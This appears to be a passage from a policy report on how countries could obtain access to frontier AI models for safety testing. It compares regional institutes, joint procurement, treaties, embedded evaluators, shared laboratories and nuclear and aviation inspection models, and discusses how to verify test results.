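Language also limits how far countries can recognize each other's results. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI agents the same tasks in English and ten other languages, with three attempts at each task. The share of tasks solved at least once was 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower in the other languages, and larger models did not close the gap. Translation errors may explain part of the difference, because the tasks were machine-translated and people checked only some of the translations. The study measured ability rather than safety, but it is a reason not to assume that a test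 result in English also holds in another language, such as Telugu.

### Regional institutes, shared tools and contracts

In Encode's plan for new safety institutes in the Global South, partners in richer countries would offer fellowships, adapt their safety methods to local conditions and send experts in an emergency. Podar and colleagues propose national institutes, but the same partnerships could support a regional one. Suppose ten countries hire 30 specialists at $50,000 a year each and budget another $500,000 a year for tokens and rented machines. The institute would cost $2 million a year, or $200,000 per country, and the $500,000 could pay for about 23 evaluations at $21,600 each. The countries would have to agree on what to test first, and each would still need a few officials who could act on the findings.

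*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, proposes starting with tests of particular services. Neighbouring countries would recognise one another's trials in health, education, farming and climate, digital identity, and cross-border payments. A trial of a health chatbot in one country would then count as evidence in its neighbours. This is more realistic than recognising tests of frontier models, because the governments can control the trials. However, a chatbot that works in one country may still misunderstand patients in another.

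Cai and Guan also recommend that countries buy AI services jointly, under contracts that make it easier to change supplier. These contracts would let the government take its data elsewhere, require documentation and open interfaces, and oblige the supplier to train local engineers. They also want the host country's regulators to be able to audit the model's weights and the origin of its training data, but a small group of countries is unlikely to get that access from the developer of a closed model. A contract also cannot override an American export ban. If a ban stopped the service, the right to move data would be more useful, because the government could switch to an open-weight model.

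Testing software is easy to share. Singapore used an open-source tool, Moonshot, for both exercises and added the multilingual test to it so that others could use it. But a model can learn the answers to a public test, so some testers keep theirs secret. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the American testing centre. A Scale executive said it was important that models had never seen them. Sharing such a test with more countries raises the chance that the questions leak.

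A country can also send its test to an institution that has the models. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes an American programme, announced in July, in which outsiders submit their own data and tasks and receive the scores of leading models. The programme is starting with models that handle images and text, in fields such as genomics and public safety, and it measures performance rather than safety. A similar service would suit the 1,500 messages about symptoms in Malawi, but would suit the energy ministry less well because the ministry would have to show another government how to attack its grid.

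### Priority for allies, or a treaty

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wants Australia to get priority access to the best American AI tools. According to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, she also said the Trump administration should not have withheld Mythos from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Giving these countries access would add little risk because they already exchange secrets. But it would help only four rich foreign governments, and a later administration could end it.

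Hosting compute might strengthen an ally's claim to pre-release access. David Wroe of Good Ancestors, an Australian organisation, told the same newspaper that the United States should build AI infrastructure in other trusted countries. Anthropic is considering Australia and a few other countries for its second group of training data centres. The governments of those countries could ask for pre-release access in return for permits and electricity. They would have to ask before construction, and the company might respond by choosing another country.

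A treaty could give more countries a right to early access to models. It might require developers to give the members' institutes a model 30 days before release, and the developers' home governments would promise not to interfere except in a defined emergency. Such a promise would be stronger than a private agreement with a developer, because breaking it would damage relations with every member. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) argues that no country can contain the risks alone and calls for a system centred on the United Nations. But the treaty would do little without the United States, where ratification requires a two-thirds majority in the Senate. The emergency exception could also cover the models that other countries most wanted to test.

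### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see how a company trains and uses its models, including unreleased ones. Six technology companies also promised an independent outside auditor or evaluator in a voluntary document they signed at the White House that month, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

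The promises are less specific about who chooses the evaluators and what they may publish. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter saying that evaluators should have full control over what they write, do no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also says companies should admit several organisations and let them disclose where they disagree. NPR found that evaluators currently work without uniform rules and have much less power than the companies they assess. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns that access alone does not make the results useful.

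Embedded evaluators help a foreign government only if it can read their findings. It could ask for a copy of every report, or nominate a specialist to join one of the teams. But another American order like the one of June 2026, which covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff, would force a Kenyan or Australian specialist to leave the team. An American evaluator could stay but might not be allowed to tell foreigners anything.

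### A laboratory that several states own

Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want states to build a frontier laboratory together. The name comes from the physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member states share the cost according to national income. Other versions of the proposal are for middle powers, countries such as Canada, Japan and Brazil that could not match American or Chinese spending on their own. The states that owned the laboratory could examine the inner workings of its models and decide when to release them.

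The cost of a shared machine depends on how close to the frontier the countries want to be. At the earlier price of $40,000 a chip, 100,000 chips cost $4 billion. If the buildings, networks and power equipment cost as much again, the total is $8 billion, or $400 million each for 20 countries. Each country's share would fund AISI at its planned budget for about five years. To stay at the frontier, the countries would need to match the leading machine of 2030, whose hardware may cost $200 billion. That would be $10 billion for each of the 20 countries, and they would then have to pay for the next machine.

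Cai and Guan suggest a smaller project, a shared centre in each region with at least 10,000 advanced chips and time reserved for the poorest countries. At the same price of $40,000 each, 10,000 chips would cost $400 million. They could hold 1,250 copies of a trillion-parameter model, far more than an evaluator needs, so such a centre makes sense mainly for countries that also want to build and run AI services.

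A shared laboratory would teach its staff how developers train large models, which would help them judge companies' claims, but it would not give them access to those companies' models. The United States could still refuse a licence for the chips, and the host country could interfere with the laboratory. The owners would also have to judge a product in which they had invested billions. The laboratory would have a harder task than CERN, which can publish its discoveries, because it would have to keep any dangerous model from outsiders and perhaps from some of its own members.

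### Nuclear inspectors and aircraft certificates

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody has diverted material to weapons. A common inspectorate for AI is attractive for the same reasons as the IAEA: countries that distrust one another could accept its findings, and it could warn them of a danger without giving them the means to cause it.

Nuclear inspectors measure a scarce physical material, and the amount present doesn't depend on the test they use. An AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and its score varies with the number of tokens it uses and the skill of the tester. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons have to accept inspection, while the five recognised nuclear powers admit inspectors only on terms they offer themselves. By contrast, an AI inspectorate would be of little use unless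 it could enter the laboratories of the United States and China. Even countries that have to accept nuclear inspection can refuse it, as North Korea did when it expelled the inspectors in 2002 and announced weeks later that it was leaving the treaty.

Podar and colleagues prefer the example of aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets common safety standards. Countries recognise one another's airworthiness certificates if the certifying country meets those standards, so Kenya doesn't have to repeat all the tests American officials did on a Boeing. Recognition can also end. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, China grounded the model in March 2019 before the United States did, and European regulators reviewed it themselves before letting it fly again.

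Aviation certification works partly because regulators have learned from decades of accidents and aircraft designs change slowly. AI developers may replace a model within three months, and Alex Mallen, a researcher quoted by NPR, says it is hard to learn much from a test beyond the specific setting it covered. A country can keep an unsafe aircraft out of its airspace, but it cannot stop a criminal abroad from using an AI model against its hospitals, so its own certificate protects it only from uses of the model within its borders. Aviation's method is still a good guide for services such as health chatbots, which a government can keep out of its clinics.

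### Does wider access spread the danger?

The main objection to these proposals is that a model that can break into computer networks is dangerous in the hands of testers too. An official could misuse it or sell access, and spies could steal it. If developers sent copies to ten institutes, and each had a 1% chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 9.6%, and one stolen copy would be enough to do harm. More testing sites also mean more chances for an accident like the one in AISI's cyber test in July.

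This argument is convincing against sending out model weights, but much weaker against the other forms of access, which leave the weights where they are. Evaluators could travel to a secure site, use the model on the developer's machines and leave with only their approved notes. The developer might see their tests, so they would have to withhold the most sensitive ones. Evaluators whom the host country refused to admit would need a secure site in a third country that both sides trusted.

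Sharing results without the model reduces the danger further. An institute could tell every government that a model had completed 31 of 40 steps in an attack on a power grid, and describe the weaknesses only to those that had the same equipment. Those governments could start repairs at once, but without the model they could not check whether a different test would have found more weaknesses.

Graded access combines these methods. Every government would receive summaries. Governments with a trained team could use an account with the ordinary safeguards, and those that had shown they could contain an agent and protect their accounts would get a version with fewer safeguards. Only a few evaluators would examine the model's internals, at a secure site. The countries would need to publish the conditions for each grade and let someone other than the developer's home government judge who had met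 them. Otherwise a country could improve its security for years and still not know why it had been refused access.

### Trusting a test that nobody else can repeat

A country has reason to be careful with test results it cannot reproduce. The institute that ran the test may have made a mistake, or softened its report to keep the goodwill of the developer or the US government. The best protection is to have another institute repeat the test independently. In the multilingual exercise, Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different systems. If two institutes with different political interests had access to a restricted model, they could repeat each other's tests on behalf of countries without access.

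A recipient can also check the testing institute's method on a model it has. It could give the institute 20 of its own secret tasks to run on both the restricted model and an open-weight one. If the institute's open-weight scores match the recipient's own, the institute's equipment and scoring probably work. This would not show whether the institute had reported the restricted model's results honestly.

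Recipients can find scoring errors by reading the test records. Suppose an automatic judge has wrongly marked 10% of an agent's attempts as safe. A recipient who reads 30 of the agent's attempts, chosen at random, has a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.9³⁰). At ten minutes each, this takes one person five hours and requires no AI chips. For the Kiswahili tests, where the judges were among the least reliable, the reader has to speak Kiswahili.
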